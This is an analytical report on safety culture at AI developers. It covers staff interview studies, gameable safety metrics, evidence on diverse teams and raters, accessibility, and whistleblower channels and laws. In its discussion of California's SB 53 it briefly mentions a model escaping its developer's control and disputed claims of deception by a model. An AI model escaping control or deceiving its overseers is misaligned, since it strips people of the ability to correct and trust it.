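Research on AI staff has relied mainly on interviews, which can show how a warning gets lost but not how often. Three studies give useful history, though they mostly concern ethical problems such as unfairness, privacy and surveillance rather than catastrophic risk.

Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). They found that companies often acted only after a problem attracted bad publicity. Much of the responsible AI work depended on individuals taking it on themselves, and company measures of success often did not reward it.

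For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people about putting ethics into practice at technology companies. The interviewees struggled to get attention in workplaces built around product launches. Companies rewarded progress on metrics, but ethical improvements were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that these staff relied on to influence other teams. Raising an ethical problem was a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

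These incentives make a launch hard to delay even if a policy allows it. Suppose an engineer's promotion depends on releasing a product by June. A colleague who asks for two more weeks of testing is asking the engineer to accept a definite loss to prevent a harm that may never happen. Even if the testing prevents that harm, it may not appear in either person's performance review.

Widder and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people who work in software and interviewed 21. Many had identified ethical problems but felt unable to resolve them because their jobs or visas were insecure or their employer's incentives discouraged it. The paper concludes that training staff to recognise problems is not enough if they lack the power to act on them. This is a serious objection to treating an AI literacy course as evidence of a safety-first culture.

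All three samples are small or self-selected. Frustrated people may be more willing to talk to researchers, and people who fear their employer may refuse. The studies also cover many kinds of company and were finished before the incidents and pauses of 2026, so they cannot establish how much power safety staff have at today's frontier developers. They are more useful for suggesting questions to ask at those developers.

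Recent company assessments only partly fill this gap. The AI Safety Index includes a survey, but each company answers on its own behalf. The EU Code lists anonymous staff surveys as one sign of a healthy risk culture, but the public may never see the results.

A better survey would borrow from the nuclear study. An outside body would select staff at random from every developer, ask them all the same questions, and publish the results for managers and other staff separately. It would also learn from Snorre A by asking about events as well as attitudes:

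- In the past year, did a launch go ahead after a tester had asked for more time?
- Has safety work counted towards your promotion, or that of anyone on your team?
- Who could delay the next release, and have you seen that person do it?

Researchers could check answers to the last question against company policy. If the policy gives the power to the head of safety but most engineers name the head of product, the company has a problem that an average score would not show. Staff might still give overly favorable answers, since many own shares that could lose value if the results were bad. They would have to state something false to do this on a question about a specific event, but they could agree that "safety comes first here" out of optimism.

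### Signs that outsiders can check

Some signs of safety culture don't depend on what staff say. They are most convincing when the company has to give something up, because a careless company would be less willing to do so. But a company can also game these signs once it knows outsiders are watching.

| Sign | How a company could game it | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It delays launches for safety reasons | Announce an unrealistic date, then present the real one as a delay | Internal plans from before the test, the result that caused the delay, and what changed |
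| It assigns many staff to safety | Move customer support or public relations staff into a "safety" department | Job descriptions, turnover, and how many people can test unreleased models |
| It reserves computing power for safety | Promise a share but give safety teams low-priority time | Records of actual use, refused requests and waiting times |
| It closes safety concerns quickly | Mark a concern as closed when someone has replied to it | A sample of closed concerns, with proof of each fix |

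Delays, such as OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, are persuasive evidence of safety culture because a company can lose revenue and prestige by delaying a model. But a company may also delay a model because it is slow, expensive or worse than a rival's, and safety is a more flattering explanation. An outsider would want to see that someone raised the safety problem before the company changed the release date.

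Computing power is easier to measure, but a percentage can be misleading. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a team working on the control of highly capable AI 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received this amount and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Even if a company kept such a promise, the team's share could fall. If the company's total computing power grew fourfold, 20% of the original amount would be 5% of the new total.

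Records of actual use are better evidence than a promise, but they have limits. It would still be worth asking what OpenAI's new monitoring caught, for example, and whether anyone acted on it, because a company could spend heavily on collecting alerts that nobody has time to read.

Closure rates can mislead as well. Suppose staff at a developer raise 50 concerns in a year and the company closes 45, a closure rate of 90%. The five open concerns might all be about the model it plans to release next week, and the company might have closed several of the others by ruling them outside the scope of its policy.

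An auditor could choose ten closed concerns at random and ask the people who raised them whether the company had fixed the problem. This check takes little effort and is fairly hard to fake, as long as those people can answer without their manager finding out.

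## What experiments show about diverse teams and accessible workplaces

An auditor who finds that a developer fixed every concern its staff raised still doesn't know which problems nobody noticed. In GOVERN 3, NIST argues for diverse teams because they notice more problems. Supporters of diversity often combine this argument with claims that diverse teams make fewer errors and are fairer places to work.

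Whether diverse teams make fewer errors, whether they notice more kinds of harm, and whether an employer treats its staff fairly are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. To measure errors, researchers have to give several teams the same task and compare their answers with the correct ones. To find out who notices which harms, they have to compare what different people object to in the same system. Evidence of fairness comes from ratings, pay and promotions, and an employer owes its staff fair treatment even if this never prevents an error.

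### An experiment with 400 engineers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test on people who build AI. The researchers asked each of about 400 machine learning engineers to write an algorithm that predicts people's maths scores from biographical details on a job application. Each engineer applied the algorithm to 20,000 new people, which produced 8.2 million predictions. The researchers had those people's real test scores, so they could measure the error in every prediction. They also changed only a candidate's recorded gender and checked whether the prediction changed.

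Most of the engineers were taking a university machine learning course and did the task as graded homework. Another 60 were freelancers, with almost four years of experience on average. The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups.

| Group | Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Biased | None | The baseline |
| Better data | Free of the sampling problem | None | Less biased predictions, and more hours of work |
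| Reminder | Biased | A plain reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly because they were less erratic |
| Reminder and guidance | Biased | The reminder and a short paper on correcting the data | Less bias among those who understood the paper, but worse results overall than with the reminder alone |

The biased data did not leave people out at random. For example, if a company tests only the women it has hired, an algorithm trained on the results has no data on the women the company turned away.

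Biased data caused most of the biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when they had it. The technical guidance worked poorly because most engineers didn't follow it. This is another reason to doubt that a training course is strong evidence of changed practice.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, engineers from minority groups, or engineers who showed less bias on an implicit association test wrote less biased code. The test is a timed sorting task meant to detect unconscious associations, in this case between gender and careers. A company that hires a woman to remove bias from her male colleagues' code is therefore relying on an effect that the researchers tested for and did not find.

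But the engineers' errors were correlated within demographic groups, especially by gender. Two men were more likely to make the same mistakes than a man and a woman were, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's. The headline of VentureBeat's *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias* presents this as a finding about individuals, although the article reports that individuals were more or less equally biased.

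### Why uncorrelated errors help

Suppose two engineers' errors average zero and have the same variance, s², which measures how widely the errors spread. If r is the correlation between their errors, the sum of the two errors has variance s² + s² + 2rs². Taking the average halves the sum and so divides its variance by four, which gives

variance of the average = s²(1 + r)/2.

If the engineers make similar mistakes, with r = 0.8, the variance is 0.9s², and averaging has achieved little. If r = 0.2, it is 0.6s². An engineer who is typically wrong by 10 points would be wrong by about 9.5 points as half of the similar pair and by about 7.7 as half of the dissimilar one. (The correlations are invented.)

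The advantage mostly disappears if one member of the dissimilar pair is much less accurate. If that person's errors have twice the variance, the average has a variance of about 0.89s², almost the same as for two similar engineers who are both accurate.

Averaging also can't remove a bias both engineers share. If both algorithms underestimate women's scores by 5 points, so does their average. Everyone in the control group had the same flawed data, whatever their gender, which may explain why mixing genders improved accuracy in the experiment while better data did more to reduce bias.

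The arithmetic depends only on the correlation between the testers' errors, so any source of independent error would work. Two men who use different data and methods might make a better pair than a man and a woman who took the same course and copied the same code. A developer can measure the correlation by comparing its testers' past mistakes.

### What happens when teams actually meet

The engineers in the experiment worked alone, and the researchers combined their predictions in pairs afterwards. In a real team, people argue, defer to the boss and misunderstand each other. Psychologists have long expected a mixed team to have more knowledge to draw on, but also that its members may divide into "us" and "them" and cooperate less. In a meta-analysis covering 38,304 teams, Traylor, Dinh and colleagues found that demographic diversity was associated with more of this division, known as social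 categorisation.

The two effects seem to roughly cancel out. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 615 reports, using searches in 13 languages and methods registered in advance.

| Type of diversity | Most common measures | Correlation with team performance |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender and age | .014 |
| Cognitive | Education level and type of degree | .020 |
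| Job-related | Length of service and function | .042 |

By the same rough guide used for safety climate, a correlation of .042 means that about 51 of every 100 teams with above-median diversity would outperform the median team, compared with 50 by chance. Wallrich and colleagues had decided beforehand that a correlation below .1 would be too small to matter, and all three results were clearly below that. Earlier meta-analyses also found very weak links, though results were usually slightly better for job-related diversity than for demographic diversity.

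Results vary widely around these averages. The researchers estimated that 80% of the underlying correlations lie between about −.17 and .21, so diversity goes with noticeably worse performance in some settings and better performance in others. Even among US federal agencies, one study found that those with more ethnic diversity performed better, and another found that they performed worse.

Teams with a mix of jobs or education did better on complex tasks, but demographically mixed teams did not. Assessing the risks of an AI model is complex work, so this gives some support to putting a lawyer, a security engineer and a nurse on the same panel. The differences were small, though, and nearly half of the studies were about management teams.

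The studies measured performance by things like productivity, creativity and financial results, which may not reflect how well a team manages risk. A panel that talks its company out of a profitable but dangerous launch could lower its financial results while doing exactly what GOVERN 3 calls for. Too few studies also recorded psychological safety for the researchers to test whether diverse teams perform better when people feel free to disagree.

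Advocates have sometimes made much stronger claims from much weaker evidence. Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive* traces a popular statistic, that diverse teams make better decisions 87% of the time, to a study that compared diverse teams with individuals rather than with other teams. Most of the benefit could therefore have come from having more than one person. The article also notes that the new meta-analysis counts equally against the claim that diversity damages teams.

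### Who notices a harm

Studies of performance can't settle whether diverse groups notice more kinds of harm. Better evidence comes from raters, the people developers pay to judge whether a chatbot's replies are safe. Developers often reduce the raters' judgements to a single label, which can hide a lot of disagreement.

Suppose 100 people rate one reply. In a group of 20 who share a background, 12 consider it unsafe, as do 16 of the other 80. Only 28 people object, so a majority vote labels the reply safe, even though most of the smaller group disagree. A filter trained on such labels will let similar replies through.

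In *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo and colleagues preserved disagreement among raters by collecting many safety ratings for each chatbot conversation, more than 100 in one part of the dataset. They also recorded the raters' gender, age and race or ethnicity, so other researchers can see how the verdict changes with the mix of raters or the method of combining ratings. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi and colleagues took a similar approach to image generators, using 1,000 prompts. They found significant differences between demographic groups in what people considered harmful, and the differences depended on the context.

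One rater still can't speak for a whole group. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski and colleagues found that giving a model annotators' demographic characteristics didn't significantly improve its predictions of how they would rate toxic comments, because people within a group also disagree with each other. A developer therefore needs many raters from each group, and a safety team can't represent a community's views by hiring one of its members.

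Disagreement among raters also doesn't show who is right. If a reply insults older people, their reaction is a large part of the harm, so the case for asking them is strong. If a reply contains working instructions for a chemical weapon, it is dangerous whether or not the raters recognise the danger, and a chemist is more likely to recognise it than a demographically balanced panel without one. The rater studies therefore support demographic diversity for judging offensive or demeaning content, but offer little support for it in assessing cyberattacks or weapons, where the missing perspective is usually technical.

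### Fair treatment as a separate claim

A company could hire a diverse team and still treat part of it unfairly. *Decoding Gender Bias* (Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre, 2024) analysed 60,000 mock video interviews on a platform for software engineers. Interviewers rated women's code and problem solving 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's on average. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average woman's rating is at about the 45th percentile of men's ratings. Automated measures of performance explained only about half of the gap. The gap disappeared when evaluators judged the code without meeting its author.

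Unequal treatment can also affect who checks whose work. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues found in *Systemic Gender Inequities in Who Reviews Code* that women at Google carried out about 25% fewer code reviews than men, partly because engineers tended to choose men to review their code. Code review can be a chore, so doing less of it isn't simply a disadvantage. But a company that cites the number of women on its engineering staff as evidence of diverse oversight should also measure how often colleagues ask those women to review work.

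Neither study shows that fairer treatment makes AI safer, but the case for fairer treatment doesn't depend on that. Wallrich and colleagues likewise say that their results don't weaken the moral and legal arguments for equal opportunity.

### Accessible tools and paid testers

Nobody seems to have measured whether accessible workplaces reduce AI risk. It is more useful to ask whether disabled staff can do particular tasks, such as reading a model's test results. An accommodation is a change to a job or workplace that lets a disabled person do the work. For a blind analyst, it might be a screen reader, which speaks the text on a screen. This accommodation fails if the dashboard shows results as pictures of graphs without any text or data behind them.

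A company could test whether its safety process is accessible by asking a blind employee to find the failed safety test, check the evidence and file an objection. If a sighted colleague needs five minutes and she needs an hour, she will probably miss the deadline when results arrive the day before a launch. The test should also cover the channel for reporting concerns. A telephone hotline may exclude a deaf engineer, and it may not be anonymous for someone whose speech is easy to recognise.

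Cost is often a weak reason to refuse an accommodation. In surveys by the Job Accommodation Network, an advice service funded by the US Department of Labor, employers have reported that around half or more of their accommodations cost nothing. Those employers had contacted the service for advice, so they may be more willing than most to make accommodations. Rebuilding an internal dashboard to make it accessible could also cost far more than buying a new chair, and it is cheaper to make the dashboard accessible from the start.

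Disabled people can also find faults in the models themselves. For *"I wouldn't say offensive but..."* (2023), Gadiraju and colleagues ran 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled people questioned a chatbot about disability and commented on its replies. Participants rarely called a reply blatantly offensive, but they objected to subtler stereotypes they knew from daily life, such as stories that treat disabled people as inspiring just for living, or in which an able-bodied person rescues them. A filter for abusive language would probably miss both. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of these problems non-disabled testers would have found.

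*"Cold, Calculated, and Condescending"* (Phutane et al., 2025) compared human ratings of 200 social media comments aimed at disabled people with ratings from toxicity classifiers and language models. The software rated the comments as less toxic than disabled participants did. Its ratings of ableism, meaning prejudice against disabled people, were inconsistent, and the language models' explanations lacked nuance and made incorrect assumptions. A developer that relies on such software will therefore probably miss some harm to disabled people, even if it asks the software about ableism directly.

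AI may also keep such testers from being hired. Glazko and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to compare a CV with versions of it that added disability-related achievements, including an award and a scholarship. The CVs with the added achievements ranked first in only a quarter of 60 trials. The study used one person's CV and an old model, so the result is weak evidence about current hiring tools, but any employer could repeat the test on its own tools.

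All of these participants gave opinions about a product. To take part in governance, testers also need to be paid, to see the product early enough to change it, and to hear what the developer did about their findings.

### Article 16 and conformance reports

Article 16 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to comply with two accessibility directives. One covers the websites and apps of public bodies. The other, the European Accessibility Act, covers certain consumer products and services, including computers, online shops and retail banking. This requirement, like the AI Act's other duties for high-risk systems, starts in December 2027 for most uses.

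The duty is clearest for systems that one of the directives already covers, such as an AI tool on a public agency's website. It is less clear for hiring software sold to private employers, because neither directive was written mainly for workplace tools. To get an accessible internal dashboard, the blind analyst would usually have to rely on a separate EU directive from 2000, which requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled staff.

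A buyer who asks whether software is accessible usually receives a conformance report, which rates the product as supporting, partly supporting or not supporting each of a set of technical criteria. Many criteria come from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, such as the requirement that ordinary text have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background. Vendors commonly write these reports themselves.

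A buyer can learn from a careful report where to expect problems, and an admission that the product only partly supports keyboard use is more informative than a page of perfect scores. But the report is a claim about one version of the product. It doesn't prove that an outsider checked the claim, that the product is still accessible after the latest update, or that a disabled person can finish a task with it. An insurer buying an AI claims tool should ask for the report and then pay a few people who use screen readers to process sample claims. The report covers design effectiveness, and the trial gives some evidence of whether the design works in practice.

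### The American reversal

The White House plan reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told NIST to remove diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change from its framework. The same passage argues that AI bought by the government should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". That is a reason to worry about models' outputs, but the plan gives no separate reason for removing GOVERN 3, which is about who takes part in risk decisions.

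The revision has been slow. In June 2026, NIST's main page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, described it as "being revised". NIST still displayed the 2023 text in August and appears not to have published a revised version by November. According to ABA Banking Journal, the trade associations that wrote to the Commerce Department in February expected "targeted modifications", which would leave most of the framework unchanged.

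NIST still addresses bias in AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that when NIST relaunched its AI consortium in May 2026, one of the six task groups was on the bias and limitations of generative tools. The government can therefore keep testing models for bias even as it removes its advice on who should do the testing.

A related executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", concerns the models that federal agencies buy. An official called diversity, equity and inclusion the "main" target of that effort, according to FedScoop's *Trump AI action plan details race with China*. The law firm Seyfarth considers the order's immediate reach relatively narrow because it focuses on procurement. R Street's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* praises the wider plan's light touch but counts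 the provisions on ideological bias among its "unnecessary regulatory elements".

There is a reasonable case for removing the diversity language. NIST presented the benefits of diverse teams without evidence, and the average effect of demographic diversity on performance is close to zero. A technical standard also loses some authority if half the country regards part of it as a political programme. Judging people by what they know avoids assuming that a woman will notice harms to women. Cowgill and colleagues' results don't support that assumption for code.

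Defenders of the language can reply that team performance is the wrong measure. People from different groups judge some harms differently, and a homogeneous team may not realise that its judgement is unusual. A voluntary framework doesn't require anyone to adopt a quota, so deleting the words mostly removes a prompt to ask who is missing from the team. The deletion could also affect accessibility, which the plan doesn't mention but GOVERN 3 lists under the same heading as diversity, equity and inclusion.

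The evidence supports rewriting GOVERN 3 more than keeping it as it is or deleting it. Under a better version, companies would identify the knowledge needed for a decision, include people likely to make different errors, consult the groups a system could harm, and make the tools usable by disabled staff. Most of this could stay under the White House's instruction, because none of it depends on the word "diversity".

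### Legal limits on hiring preferences

An American employer could not safely comply with GOVERN 3 by hiring people for their race or sex, even if NIST left the text unchanged. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating on those grounds. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else. Decisions from 1979 and 1987 still allow limited voluntary plans to correct a clear imbalance, but an employer that relies on them today takes a considerable legal risk.

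EU law is slightly more permissive. Employers may prefer a candidate of the under-represented sex over an equally qualified candidate of the other sex, as long as the preference isn't automatic and they consider each candidate's circumstances.

US law treats disability differently from sex in hiring. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations unless these would cause undue hardship, and it gives non-disabled people no right to sue because an employer favoured a disabled candidate. A US developer therefore runs much less legal risk by recruiting a tester because she is blind than by recruiting one because she is a woman.

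For other roles, the safer approach is to define the missing expertise and let anyone who has it apply. An insurer whose model performs badly on claims written in Spanish can require fluent Spanish, but not as a pretext for choosing people by ethnicity. Employers can also advertise more widely and assess code without seeing the author's name, neither of which gives anyone preference.

### What an auditor can still check

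These legal and political limits do not prevent a company from recording who took part in a decision and what they knew. For example, an insurer that wants to deploy an AI model to decide which injury claims need investigation could list the expertise it needs before choosing the reviewers. An auditor could later compare that list with the record.

| What to check | Evidence | A problem it could reveal |
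|---|---|---|
| Missing expertise | A list drawn up before the review | Nobody on the panel had ever handled an injury claim |
| Participation | The date on which each reviewer received the test results | The accessibility specialist saw them after the launch |
| Influence | Written objections, the replies and any changes | The panel raised nine objections and none changed the product |
| Accessibility | Records of disabled testers completing real tasks | Claimants who use screen readers couldn't submit evidence |
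| Raters | The number of raters and their backgrounds | Everyone who rated the replies was under 30 |

*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes a machine-readable format with a field for the demographics of the people who labelled a dataset, which makes this information easier to inspect. Companies should publish these demographics only as totals, and only for large enough groups, because a table describing five people could reveal who they are. They should never require anyone to disclose a disability to complete a staffing chart.

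To test whether the panel's composition helped, which attendance records can't show, the insurer could plant 40 known faults in a test version of the model and give it to two panels separately. Suppose a panel of three engineers finds 24 of the faults, and a panel of an engineer, a claims handler and a screen-reader user finds 22, including 9 that the first panel missed. The mixed panel finds slightly fewer faults, but adding its findings to the engineers' raises the total from 24 to 33.

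## What staff reports and whistleblowers reveal

A reviewer who finds a fault in a model can help only if she tells someone with the power to fix it. That is usually her manager, who may have caused the problem or may lose a bonus over it. A speak-up channel lets her report the fault to someone else. Outsiders rarely see these reports, so much of what the public knows about dissent inside AI companies comes from people who resigned or signed an open letter.

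### From report to closure

Suppose an engineer on the research lead's team notices that the risk assessment for the next model leaves out three failed tests. The launch is ten days away, and the chief technology officer has already signed the assessment. The engineer fills in a web form run by an outside supplier and attaches the test logs. The form gives her a case number and a password so she can answer an investigator's questions anonymously. If she couldn't reply, the investigation might end at the first thing the investigator didn't understand.

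Next, someone has to judge how serious and urgent the report is. That person should be outside the engineer's chain of command, which rules out the research lead and the chief technology officer. The head of internal audit is a good choice because he reports to the board, though he would probably need a technical adviser who had no part in the release. With ten days left, the board's risk committee can't wait for its quarterly summary. A written rule that every claim that someone withheld test results must reach the committee within 24 hours would mean nobody has to decide under pressure whether to bother the directors.

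The research lead may have an innocent explanation, such as a broken simulation that made the three tests meaningless. IZA World of Labor, which summarises economic research for policymakers, lists mistaken reports among the drawbacks of internal channels. But the company should protect the engineer even if she was wrong, as long as she had reasonable grounds for concern. Otherwise staff will wait to report concerns until they are certain, and by then the model may be on the market.

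The engineer also needs to hear back. A 2019 EU directive requires organisations with 50 or more staff to have an internal reporting channel, as the anti-corruption centre U4 notes. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and up to three months to give feedback, which would be far too slow for this launch. The company should close the case only after the people deciding on the release have seen the three results and the engineer has had a chance to dispute the outcome.

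Anonymity will protect an employee who reports failed tests less than she might expect. If only four people saw the results, the research lead can guess who reported them. The investigator can make guessing harder by requesting the logs for several models at once. The company can also check for retaliation by tracking whether any of the four loses pay, projects or a promotion over the following year.

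### Why more reports can be a good sign

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies, using data from a firm that runs reporting systems. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. This is the best evidence against a board treating a doubling in reports as a sign that the company is getting worse.

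CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier draft of the study, which covered just over 900 companies. Companies whose use of internal whistleblowing systems was one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its system more than 84% of companies do.

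Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits, which suggests that reports don't simply track the number of problems. Stubben and Welch infer that managers learn about trouble from reports early enough to deal with it. That is plausible, but well-run companies might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Companies with more reports were also more profitable and, in a subsample, had stronger corporate governance. The reports also covered matters such as harassment, theft and accounting, so the study doesn't show that a reporting channel would stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

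Some executives nevertheless told the researchers that their goal was to receive no reports. In NAVEX's *Whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies*, Stubben and Welch point out that a company can achieve this by not telling staff about the reporting system. NAVEX supplied their data and benefits from this argument because it sells reporting systems, but simple arithmetic supports the argument.

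Suppose staff have noticed 20 serious problems, each known to one person, and each person independently has a 2% chance of reporting. The chance that nobody reports anything is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

Suppose 20 employees at a company each know of a different serious problem, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The company's log of serious problems would be empty about two years out of three. If each person had a 50% chance of reporting, the chance of an empty log would be about one in a million. An empty log is therefore reassuring only if separate evidence shows that staff speak up, such as a steady flow of reports about minor faults.

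### OpenAI's exit agreements and Jan Leike's resignation

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred anyone who signed it from mentioning that it existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature. Within days, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from their promises.

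The documents and OpenAI's reversal leave little doubt that the agreements existed. They don't show that the company ever took anyone's equity, and what Altman knew is still disputed. But the threat of losing equity could have kept former staff quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, so their silence before that month is very weak evidence that they had no complaints.

Jan Leike resigned the same month. He had co-led the team to which OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power, and he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and said the company was committed to doing it.

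Leike was in a good position to know whether his own team had the resources it needed. His broader claim about OpenAI's culture is one senior person's judgement, made after he had lost an argument about priorities. Anonymous accounts of refused requests for computing power support his claim about resources, but they may have come from his former colleagues and so may not be fully independent. OpenAI hasn't published records of those requests, which would settle the matter.

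### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the AI risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also wanted companies to support open criticism and not retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was important and already had an anonymous hotline.

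The letter describes no incident, so it can't establish that a company ignored a specific danger. It does show that six people with experience inside these companies thought it unwise to sign their names, even though at least one company had a hotline.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies took a much smaller risk by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone.

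The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories of this call. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not a pause, and disagreed about how useful that ability would be. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

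OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

The letter is good evidence that concern about the pace of AI reaches the top of several companies. It shows little about how any of them treats dissent, because an engineer who signs the same statement as her chief executive is hardly defying him. It also doesn't show whether she could have delayed her own company's last release.

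### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving AI. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Neither company immediately responded to a request for comment. Anthropic had recently announced steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

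Coxon later told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that the pressure to win would lead companies to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports both remarks and adds that he had spent only four months at Anthropic, after working at OpenAI. He left before his equity vested, so he had no Anthropic shares to protect. That makes his account of his motives more believable without making his forecast more accurate.

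Coxon also claimed that people building AI privately believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that staff take the danger seriously. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he put his own estimate of the risk above 10% within ten years and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger was speaking for himself, and he also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best". His reply supports Coxon's account of what some staff believe, but neither man described a breach of Anthropic's safety policy that an investigator could check.

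### Staff protections in California

SB 53 addresses part of the "Right to Warn" letter. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who warn the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, even if no law has been broken.

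Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway.

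A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, and only if it arises in one of a few ways, such as a model escaping its developer's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that this high threshold could discourage reports, because nobody can easily calculate how many people a new kind of AI failure would hurt. The engineer with the three missing tests might do better to report that her company had broken its own published framework, because California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 to the government.

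LawAI identifies several other gaps. The law doesn't cover most contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. It also doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million. A lawsuit is a more serious deterrent, but the employee has to file it herself.

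The Attorney General must also be able to understand the reports. The office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. One expert would help, but without access to the model, that person might struggle to assess a disputed claim about biological weapons or deception by the model.

### The European reporting tool

The European AI Office opened its own whistleblower channel in late November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can report in any official EU language and stay anonymous while they answer follow-up questions and check progress through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Members of the public have a separate complaints form, but they must give their names.

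People who used the EU's AI whistleblower tool in its first eight months had to rely mainly on its confidentiality, because legal protection from retaliation began only in August 2026. The Commission acknowledged this gap, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. EU law now covers more kinds of people than California's, but it protects reports of breaches of the law, so it may not cover someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule.

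| Situation | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor reports that a developer broke AI law | Probably unprotected, unless a court treats her as an employee | Protected |
| A product engineer warns the authorities of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law | Unclear, because she may not be a covered employee | Probably unprotected |
| An employee reports a false public statement about catastrophic risk to the authorities | Protected | Protected if the statement breaches the AI Act |
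| An employee goes to a newspaper after the authorities fail to act | Not explicitly protected | Protected in some circumstances, if she reported a breach of EU law |

Deployers' staff have fewer specialised routes for reporting concerns than developers' staff. If a claims handler in California thinks her insurer's model rejects valid claims, she would have to rely on general whistleblower law, because SB 53 covers only frontier developers. A claims handler in the EU may have to use the insurer's internal channel or report to a national authority, because the AI Office's reporting tool covers only certain AI systems.

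### Federal bills

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, including those who report that an AI company failed to respond properly to a specific danger. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block, but the bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

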